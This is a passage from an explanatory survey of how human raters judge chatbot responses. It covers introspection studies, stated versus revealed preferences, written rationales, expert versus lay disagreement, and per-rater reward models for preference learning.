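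Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible cause, much as they would when explaining a stranger's choice. Their answer is right only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In the halo experiment with the Belgian lecturer, students who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his accent and looks had made them dislike him.

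Another study tested when such reports are accurate. Women read a job application that varied in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. The correlation between their reports and the actual effects was 0.94 for intelligence, but −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Other people, who read only a summary of the five details, guessed the effects about as well in every case. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

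These results are less conclusive than they look. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a value of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admit their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

### How well people know their own weights

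People seem to know their weights much better when the attributes have labels. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes of each option listed in a table. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

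These reports also pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, because they were more accurate than observers' inferences. The researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to infer the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The average for participants who chose homes was also higher than the 0.44 that 147 decision scientists had predicted.

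About half of those participants relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. A more serious limitation is that participants saw the attributes laid out in a table. Morris and colleagues accept that people may know less about their weights without one. Raters of chatbot responses have no such table, and they may not know which features made a response seem accurate.

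Even when people describe their priorities fairly accurately, those descriptions can imply different choices from the ones they make. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared what parents said mattered in a school with weights estimated from their choices. Using the self-reported weights would have changed about 16% of 2,828 choices.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

PRISM allows a similar comparison for chatbots. Before using any of the models, its participants rated how important various attributes of a response were to them. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared these stated priorities with the 29,347 ratings that 1,396 of the participants later gave. The comparison covered seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, covering several viewpoints, and reflecting the participant's values.

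Most people said that most of these were important. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting one's values averaged 54.2. The researchers therefore measured how far each attribute stood above or below a person's own average. They then let the weight on an attribute depend on this relative priority:

weight on attribute = average weight + γ × stated priority

If γ is zero, knowing what people say they value doesn't help predict what they reward. To estimate γ, the researchers also needed to know how factual or safe each response was, which they measured in three ways. The table uses factuality as an example and gives the average γ across all seven attributes, in rating points per standard deviation of stated priority.

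| Measure | How it measures factuality | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text feature | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combined text features | Twelve features, weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions | How factual other participants found the chosen responses from the same chatbot | 0.85 | 0.23 |

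Raters' stated priorities had no average link with their ratings when attributes were measured by single text features, but the link was clearly positive when attributes were measured by other people's perceptions. With the perception measure, someone who placed an attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities gave it 0.85 points more weight. The link for combined features fell in between, but the data don't clearly separate it from either of the other two.

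To check whether the positive link arose only because good chatbots are good at everything, the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute. The average γ fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the right attribute when they used perceptions alone. Removing each chatbot's general quality from the calculation left a smaller but still clear link of 0.29. People who say they value an attribute seem to favour chatbots that others see as strong on that attribute in particular.

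Much of the apparent gap between raters' stated reasons and their ratings may therefore come from text features that measure safety and factuality poorly. Phrases urging caution had almost no relationship with how safe raters found a response, and the density of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relationship with how factual they found it. Raters tended to find longer responses more factual, but this association was also weak. A researcher using only these text features might have concluded that raters don't know what they value.

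The third measure could show a stronger link simply because it averages many people's views, which makes it less noisy than a count of words in one response. Participants also described only the responses they had rated highest. Most importantly, the measure records whether chatbots seemed factual to other people, not whether they were right. If most participants mistook polish for accuracy, someone who valued accuracy would favour the polished chatbots, and the analysis would count this as a match between priorities and ratings.

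### Asking for shorter answers

The survey didn't ask about length, but length had the largest weight of any feature at 5.56 points, ahead of similarity to the prompt (3.69) and lists and headings (1.93). People's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't detectably predict how much length affected their ratings.

Participants' comments did match what moved their ratings. After each conversation, participants could write feedback in their own words, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer responses. They found at least one request for shorter responses from 7% of participants and at least one for longer responses from 24%. People who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The researchers estimate that someone who did so in half of those conversations would have a weight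 about three points lower, or roughly half the average.

The link remained when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining a rating they had already given. But comments had no detectable link with ratings from the same conversation. People may complain about length after choosing a long response, which would hide the link. The rules also missed about four-fifths of the requests a human reader would have found, and about a quarter of the requests they flagged were mistaken.

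A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness. Asking about length works because people can see it and have a word for it. But few would write "I trust answers that sound confident", even if they do trust such answers.

### Lasting differences between raters

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much people's weights differ, adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings. On this adjusted scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses when the other measured features are equal. They found clear, lasting differences between people for five of the twelve features, including refusals and lists.

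This supports the voting view. But the weight given to length varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. Length counted for more after long prompts and on controversial topics, which explains some of that variation. The evidence for lasting differences between people also depends on the statistical model. A method with fewer assumptions gave a range for length wide enough to include no difference.

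Estimating any one person's weights was much harder. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half, the weights from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. The differences between participants' weights could still be real. Most people had only about six conversations, so even simulated data with lasting differences of the estimated size gave correlations almost as low.

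Personal information added little to predictions. A pooled model correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher in 65.8% of pairs. Adding that person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770 pairs. Of the twelve additions tested, only this one had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and with that many tests the result could be luck. Using stated priorities to adjust the weights on text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 points. A more flexible pooled model raised accuracy by 1.11 points without any personal information.

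These figures apply to short histories and to chatbots from 2023, so they don't measure how well a developer could predict someone's preferences after hundreds of conversations. Still, they show that a real difference across a population can be of little use for predicting one person's preferences.

### Reasons for a particular choice

Besides stating their general priorities, PRISM's participants rated how much each attribute had mattered when they chose their favourite response. People who found a response unusually creative, by their own standards, tended to say that creativity had mattered. Across attributes, the standardised association between perceiving an attribute and saying it mattered was 0.55, compared with 0.01 for the matching measured text feature and 0.03 for length.

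Participants gave their perceptions and reasons together, in similar words and after making their choice, so the two may match closely partly because participants wanted to be consistent. We would also expect a weak match with measured features if people reason about qualities rather than word counts. In other comparisons, the features found by Movva and colleagues' method matched raters' written explanations 60.4% of the time, and de Langis and Kang found only partial overlap between the words people highlight and the words readers look at.

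A rationale can still help separate the four causes of the layperson's vote. "I know the limit, but I wanted a clear leaflet" points to different weights. "It gives the correct maximum of twelve tablets" shows that the layperson noticed the dose but misperceived it. "More accurate and informative" is less useful, because the layperson might have believed the number or never read it. None of these replies can show what made the leaflet seem accurate. Only an experiment that varies the tone or layout while keeping the facts the same could show that.

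### What annotators wrote about their preferences

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, introduced the first public general-purpose collection of written reasons for preferences. It used the response pairs from HelpSteer2. Annotators first scored both responses on the five HelpSteer attributes. They then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in free text. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses. The public dataset has 24,698 explanations, averaging about 100 words each.

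The researchers used a language model to classify what the explanations discussed. An explanation could mention several things.

| Reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Tone, such as friendly, funny or authoritative | 5.9% |
| Agreeing with the user or matching their style | 1.4% |

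Wang and colleagues think the low figures for tone and agreement show that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. The guidelines told annotators to prioritize following the prompt's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to search the internet when unsure. The guidelines may well have helped, but the figures would look the same if tone had made responses seem correct. A rater misled by a confident tone, as Hosking's raters seem to have been, would call the response accurate, not authoritative. The annotators had also just scored each response for helpfulness and correctness, so those words were fresh in their minds.

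The order of the responses may also have influenced annotators without their reporting it. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last. If order did influence them, they would be no more likely to mention it than the people who chose the stockings on the right.

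The classification also leaves out dissenting explanations, because the researchers took only one explanation for each pair, from an annotator whose preference matched the overall result. Like the filtering of HelpSteer2's scores, this selection would leave out the doctor, whose explanation might be the only one to point out that the limit is eight tablets. That information would be more useful to a developer than another vote, because anyone can check it.

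### Training on written reasons

If explanations contain information that the labels lack, training on them should produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained one version to write an annotator's explanation and then name the better response, and another to name only the better response. The table compares their accuracy on RewardBench with that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

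| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Difficult chat | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then the better response | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| One-sentence statement of preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only the better response | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A Bradley–Terry score | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

Learning the explanations lowered overall accuracy by about two points. It helped slightly with difficult chat questions, the category closest to the training data, and did the most harm in mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model learns why one response is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by copying people's explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's argument suggests a possible reason, since a plausible explanation may leave out what decided the choice. A more mundane possibility is that a model learning to reproduce a 100-word explanation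 is trained mostly on the wording and very little on the verdict.

When the model learned from up to three people's explanations per pair instead of one person's, its accuracy rose from 86.1 to 88.1 overall and from 71.7 to 82.2 on difficult chat questions. Different annotators may have noticed different strengths and faults, but the model also had more text to learn from.

The experiment used only about 6,600 pairs, and annotators got little guidance on how to write their reasons, so it doesn't rule out better results with other data. Some newer reward models, including those trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, write critiques before scoring. These critiques can be useful without matching any rater's thoughts, as long as they improve the model's judgement. Training on raters' own rationales makes more sense when the aim is to learn how a particular person judges.

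### Personal styles of explanation

People explain their judgements in recognisably different ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied two datasets in which the same four annotators labelled every item and explained each label. In one, the annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which annotator wrote an explanation, then tested it on new items. After they removed much of the effect of the item's content, the classifier was right about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they averaged 50 explanations from one annotator, it was right about 96% of the time.

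Some of this style was writing habit. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another most often used the first person and words such as "might". The classifier also had access to the labels, which the four annotators used in different proportions. The researchers then trained language models to imitate each annotator, and tried to capture more than differences in labels. For the sentence task, they rewarded the model for preferring the target annotator's explanation to one by a colleague who had given the same label. This produced more recognisable imitations than ordinary fine-tuning, which in turn worked better than prompting a model with the annotator's past examples.

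Four annotators are too few to show how much people differ in general, and none of them was choosing between chatbot responses. PRISM gives some evidence that raters' reasons are also consistent when they make that kind of choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu split each participant's conversations in half and found that the importance given to an attribute in one half correlated with its importance in the other at 0.55 to 0.76. The correlation was 0.29 to 0.54 when they compared only relative importance, so that people who rate everything highly didn't inflate the figure. For weights on measured features, the average correlation between halves was 0.02.

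A reward model could therefore learn how a rater explains ratings more easily than it could learn how much weight the rater gives each feature. That would be only partly useful. The layperson may write "accurate and informative" about every confident answer, and a model that reproduces this phrase has learned a stable habit without learning that confidence causes it.

### Turning preferences into principles

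A developer can look for written rules that would reproduce raters' choices instead of asking raters for their reasons. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to a list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by starting with the judgements and searching for the principles.

A language model first processes one labelled pair at a time and generates rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each rule to the labelled pairs and records which response the rule favours, or that the rule isn't relevant. The method discards rules that rarely apply or don't help predict the labels, and ranks the rest by their correct predictions minus their incorrect ones. The top-ranked rules form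 the constitution.

The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval, where four people had judged each of 648 pairs. They derived the rules from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. With the original labels, a language model that followed the rules did about as well as one asked to pick the better response. This comparison revealed little about the rules, because the model already shared most people's preferences. The researchers therefore reversed every label and repeated the experiment. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels when it followed the new rules and 27% without them, so the rules had captured information about the labels that the model didn't otherwise use. When the researchers derived the rules from 324 pairs and tested them on the other 324, the figures were 61% and 34%.

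The suggested rules resemble the guesses of Nisbett and Wilson's observers, since both come from outsiders looking for plausible reasons. Unlike those guesses, or a rater's own rationale, each rule then has to predict actual choices. But Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the list loses information and that other lists could fit the same data. If longer responses usually contain more detail, "choose the longer response" and "choose the more detailed response" will make nearly the same predictions, and the labels can't show which rule people were following.

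The test also depends on whether the language model has accurate information. Suppose one candidate rule is "choose the more accurate answer". If the model wrongly treats twelve paracetamol tablets a day as safe, the rule will seem to explain the two votes for the polished answer. If the model uses the correct limit of eight, those votes will count against the rule, even if the layperson was trying to follow it.

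## Do expertise and background change what raters reward?

Doctors and laypeople may reward different answers for several reasons. Even if both want the more accurate answer, laypeople may miss a wrong paracetamol limit that doctors catch. Doctors may also care about different attributes, such as whether an answer mentions liver disease. And people's backgrounds may give them different values or tastes, for example about whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all. A developer who sees the two groups disagree needs to know which reason is responsible, because only a missed error makes one side plainly wrong.

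### Errors that laypeople miss

Some of the best evidence comes from machine translation, where experts and non-experts have scored the same sentences on the same scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined translations from a 2020 competition. Crowdworkers and professional translators separately rated each sentence from 0 to 6. Other professionals marked the errors in each sentence. The penalty was usually five points for a serious error and one point for a minor one. The table shows four of the ten English-to-German translations.

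| Translation | Crowd rating | Professional rating | Error points (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translation, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd's ratings of the ten translations differed by at most half a point, while the professionals' ratings spanned nearly two points. The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowd rated the best machine translation above the paraphrased human one. The machine translations lost about four times as many points for mistranslated words and phrases as the ordinary human translations did.

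The crowdworkers may have overlooked these mistakes, or seen them and minded less. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project on 11 languages in which crowdworkers also scored machine translations higher than professionals did. When those crowdworkers edited the translations, they corrected very little, which suggests they hadn't noticed many mistakes, although they may also have left some uncorrected to save effort.

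Translation systems have improved a great deal since then. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared professional translations of 15 recent novels with translations by a system built on a language model. Preferences varied mostly by book, and readers often preferred whichever version they believed was human. When the differences are this subtle, readers' beliefs about the source may affect their preferences as much as any error does.

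Medicine is closer to the paracetamol case. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site. Four physicians graded the answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each judged ten answers without knowing their source. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

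The laypeople therefore noticed only a little of the difference that the physicians saw. But the 87% overstates how gullible they were, because the "low accuracy" group includes answers that most physicians had marked "maybe". The doctors' answers may have done badly because they were harder to follow. Laypeople rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for the AI answers, and at least one published example of a doctor's answer is full of typing errors.

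Laypeople didn't distinguish much between recent chatbots either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave uniformly favourable ratings to medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The five physicians in the study flagged very few invented facts, so the answers may have contained few for the laypeople to miss.

Similarly, laypeople in *Objection Overruled!* (2024) who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. Only laypeople rated the advice, so this could mean that they missed errors or that they sensibly preferred a clear answer. The researchers note that lawyers often hedge, and they didn't match the two sources' advice for complexity.

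### What experts care about

Experts might also reward different answers than non-experts do, even when both groups notice the same things. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better answer from pairs of long answers and explain their choices. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 expert explanations and 6 crowdworker explanations, while crowdworkers based their choice on conciseness or specific detail more often than experts did. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each.

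The experts may have mentioned accuracy more often because they found more mistakes, not because they cared more about it, since a rater who finds no error has no reason to write about one. Their explanations were also about three times as long, which left more room to mention everything, and the two groups judged different questions. The emphasis both groups placed on ease of understanding is harder to explain in these ways, and it suggests that their priorities overlap more than one might expect.

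In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each judge 25 pairs of answers in their own field, and ten laypeople per field judge the same pairs. GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with the laypeople 80% of the time, but with the dietitians only 64% of the time and the psychologists 60%. With 25 pairs per field, these gaps amount to only four or five pairs.

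The experts' explanations show how knowledge can shape preferences that look like matters of taste. One psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. Another called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. A layperson could find nothing false in that answer and miss the problem. GPT-4, by contrast, tended to treat more detail as a sign of clarity.

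MultiPref allows a much larger comparison. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, rated each pair (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as an answer, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

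The 9.2% may not reflect expertise at all. Suppose experts and crowdworkers are exactly alike, and each rater independently has an 80% chance of picking the better response. Two raters then agree on the better response 64% of the time and on the worse one 4% of the time. Among pairs where both groups are unanimous, they would name opposite winners in

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 11%

of cases. So random error alone could produce this many reversals. A fairer test would compare experts with other experts, but MultiPref has only two for each pair.

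Three recent language models that Jha used as judges provide better evidence of a real difference. All three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the expert labels were just noisier, the most consistent judges should have shown the largest gap, but they showed the smallest. The cause is unknown, but developers may have trained these models mostly on crowdworkers' preferences, which would make the models a poor substitute for experts. The data also can't show which group was right. Zhang and colleagues found that many MultiPref disagreements are about length or format, where a graduate degree may make little difference.

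### How often experts disagree

Experts often disagree with each other, so a developer can't simply treat their judgement as the standard. The table compares the agreement found in three studies with the agreement that random answers would produce.

| Experts | Judgement | Agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | Better of two answers | 75% | 50% |
| Clinical psychologists | Better of two answers | 72% | 50% |
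| MultiPref experts | Better of two answers, or a tie | 50% | At least 33% |
| Physicians | Whether an answer meets one criterion | 78% | 65% |

The last row comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with chatbots. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a response met a written criterion. In nearly all cases two physicians judged the same response against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. That is nearly two-thirds of the 35% expected if both had approved at random at the overall approval rate of 77%.

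Differences in how lenient physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat most of the remaining 81.8% as noise specific to each case. That probably overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for how good each response was, so real differences in quality are counted in the 81.8%.

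Physicians seem to disagree more over missing information than over medical uncertainty. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% where neither problem applied. If the question about paracetamol hadn't specified a healthy adult, one doctor might approve the eight-tablet limit and another might fault the answer for not asking about liver disease. A developer can reduce this disagreement by writing fuller questions, though question type explained only about 3% of the variation.

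Some of the disagreement may come from physicians contradicting themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice and confirmed their earlier diagnosis of one borderline condition only 53% of the time. HealthBench has no repeated judgements, so nobody knows how much of its disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency.

Professional translators were more uniform, but they differed in what they penalised. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, each of the six English-to-German professionals gave a total of error points within about 20% of the average. Among the Chinese-to-English professionals, one deducted nearly twice the average for poor fluency and another deducted only a little over half the average.

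Experts can also respond to things unrelated to quality. Shekar and colleagues had six physicians compare GPT-3's answers with doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in their accuracy ratings. Three other physicians, who knew the source, rated the AI answers as clearly less accurate. A developer who gives experts' ratings more weight would also give more weight to this kind of prejudice.

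### Expertise that raters claim for themselves

A developer also has to find out who the experts are, and recruitment websites usually rely on what people say about themselves. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested whether these self-descriptions identify experts, using a task with right answers. In the study, 73 people each read 48 Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, a person in general or one specific person.

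| Raters | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed skills in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers without that claim | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

Claiming expertise made no useful difference. Hartmann suspects that "English language", the closest category on the recruitment site, didn't clearly mean linguistics. The students did better than the crowdworkers even though English wasn't their first language, but with only seven students, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped.

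Choosing people by their results is more promising. When Hartmann removed raters who had failed the attention checks and kept the better half of the rest, the remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%. Eighteen of them were crowdworkers, so the pool included capable people whom the self-description hadn't identified. But this average is too high, because Hartmann used the same answers to select these people and to score them. A developer would need one set of questions to choose raters and another to test them.

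The most common answer among the self-declared experts and the students, about a dozen people per comment, was right 86.2% of the time. This fits the noise view, which predicts that pooling answers works well when people make different mistakes. The exceptions were comments where many people made the same mistake. For example, the instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many raters reasoned that a statement about everyone is general and chose the other category.

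### Background and judgements of safety

Differences in values are harder to study because there is no correct answer to check ratings against. Researchers can only test whether groups of raters judge the same responses differently, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The largest public resource for studying how raters' backgrounds affect their judgments is DICES, in which large, diverse groups of raters judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations. Having so many ratings per conversation makes it possible to compare groups on the same text, but a difference found in these conversations may not extend to other topics. The researchers also say that more work is needed to distinguish ratings that reflect sincere beliefs from those that result from carelessness or poorly designed questions.

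*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed these ratings by gender, age, education and ethnicity. It trained a separate model for each group to predict the group's majority judgement, then looked for rules on which the models differed. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled the response unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

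Any of the explanations for the doctor and the layperson could apply to the tea. The college-educated raters might have thought of a serious illness that starts with a cough, or believed that a chatbot should never give medical advice. The other group might have valued practical help more, perhaps because seeing a doctor is expensive. Education is also related to age and income, and a search for rules that separate groups will find some by chance. The researchers don't claim that education caused the difference.

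Sometimes a person's background gives them knowledge that others lack. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites a study of tweets about gangs, in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. If the community members understood slang or local references that the students missed, they were the experts, whatever their formal education, and the disagreement was about what the tweets meant rather than about values.

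A smaller study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), found that location, first language and experience had no statistically significant effect on which responses people preferred overall. The 57 participants chose between harmful or biased chatbot responses and versions that a second model had rewritten to remove the harm. They chose the rewritten version 66.8% of the time.

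Native English speakers chose the rewritten version 68.7% of the time and others 64.2%, a difference of 4.5 points. With 57 people, this result can't rule out a fairly large effect. If all 684 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. But each person made 12 choices, and one person's choices tend to be alike. If they correlate at just 0.1, the 288 choices by the 24 non-native speakers are equivalent to only 137 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 10 points, so the true difference could be zero or well over ten points.

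Candello and colleagues did find differences when they looked at each criterion separately. On questions about fairness, people's first language and location clearly affected their choices, and non-native speakers had 85% lower odds than native speakers of choosing the rewritten version. The two groups may have different ideas of fairness, since the difference was clearest on a question about marriage. They may also have reacted differently to the writing, because some of the rewritten responses were in awkward English.

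The findings on experience are much weaker. Only six people had done annotation work before, and only eight had no experience with AI. The paper's table lists 420 choices for the six annotators, although 12 choices each would make 72. All 57 people also worked for the same company, so they were probably more alike than the users of a public chatbot. A study of background needs many people in each group and more variety than one employer's hiring is likely to produce, so collecting more choices per person wouldn't solve these problems.

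### Whose judgement to use for what

These results leave developers with three main options: giving experts' ratings more weight, asking people to judge only what they can judge well, or helping laypeople check answers. None of the studies above compares all three, but they provide some evidence about each.

**Giving experts more weight** is the simplest option. If the doctor's vote counted three times, the plain paracetamol answer would win three votes to two. Raters who check facts are usually a minority, and the extra weight would also correct for that. The translation results support this approach where accuracy matters most, because the professionals separated good translations from bad ones far more clearly than the crowd did.

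One expert isn't enough, though. If the dietitians shared a standard and made independent mistakes, their 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 94% of the time. If they disagreed because they had different priorities, adding more dietitians would only show which priorities most of them held. Giving the doctor an extra vote also gives the doctor more influence on every question, including those where the doctor has no special expertise, such as how friendly an answer should sound.

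Experts are also expensive. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per comparison, and each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking of translation systems needs about 950 professional ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

Whether expert labels are worth the expense depends on how they will be used. MultiPref's six chatbots ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels. Jha calculated that this was partly luck, and that switching groups would change at least one position in a ranking of ten similar chatbots 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so opposite preferences between the groups could still affect it even if they cancel out in a ranking, but Jha didn't train one to test this.

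**Sending each attribute to suitable raters** keeps doctors from deciding every score. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand. With five physicians and ten laypeople, this may be chance, but it's a reason to ask laypeople about clarity rather than rely on a doctor's score.

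Matching physicians to questions by specialty may not be necessary. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often on questions within their own specialty as on questions outside it. This is a weak test, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions they had judged. It also measured agreement, not accuracy, so cardiologists might still judge cardiology questions more accurately than other physicians do.

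Deciding which answers need an expert is harder than deciding which topics do. A developer could send every medical question to a doctor, but sending only the doubtful answers would cost less. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether language models could find the medical answers that clinicians considered incomplete. The models did little better than guessing, scoring between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review most of the dataset.

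**Giving laypeople tools for checking** would keep the cost down and leave them free to weigh the results as they like. One such tool is asking them to mark errors. The professionals who marked errors separated human from machine translations more clearly than those who gave a single rating, and Hosking and colleagues' raters gave scores that matched the errors better after looking for them. But marking errors can't help someone who doesn't recognise them. The crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' comparison had documents to consult and mostly checked whether those documents supported a statement, which covered only part of each answer.

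An automated checker could point out likely errors instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared two such checkers with physicians on 100 AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians found at least one error in 57 messages, and the checkers in 43 and 36. Physicians reported more clinical reasoning errors (54, against 43 and 36) and far fewer communication problems (16, against 37 and 32). A layperson relying on either checker would therefore have received many warnings about unclear wording and missed some of the medical mistakes.

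Newer models may make better checkers. In the pronoun study, the best language model was right 94.5% of the time, more often than the majority vote and all but one person. That task had a fixed set of answers and clear definitions, which medical conversations usually lack.

A checker can also catch a false statement more easily than an omission. If an answer wrongly gives a daily limit of twelve tablets, a layperson can look up the number, or a model can flag it. But if the answer leaves out the limit, the layperson has to know that it should have included one.

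## Can each rater's weights be learned?

A developer could learn a separate set of weights for each rater instead of merging the judgements of doctors and laypeople. The reward model would then predict what a particular rater prefers, which could settle a disagreement about length or tone without a vote. It wouldn't correct an error that a rater missed, though, because if a layperson preferred the response with the wrong dose, the model would learn to predict that preference.

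### Shared features and personal weights

Most raters give far too few judgements to train a reward model each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a compromise, the reward-feature model. All raters share one set of learned features, and each rater has a short list of weights on them. For rater h, the score of response y to prompt x is

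r_h(x, y) = w_h1 × φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 × φ₂(x, y) + … + w_hd × φ_d(x, y)

where each φ is a feature and each w is that rater's weight on it. This is the weighted sum used in policy capturing, except that nobody picks the features in advance. Every preference pair comes with an anonymous rater number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula as usual, but it adjusts the features and everyone's weights together to fit the recorded choices.

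For a new rater, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, using logistic regression on a few comparisons. Suppose polish is the only feature, and the rater picks the more polished response in seven of ten pairs that differ by one unit of polish. The best-fitting weight is then ln(7/3), or 0.85. Two fewer such picks would lower the weight to zero and two more would raise it to 2.20, so ten choices give only a rough estimate of one weight.

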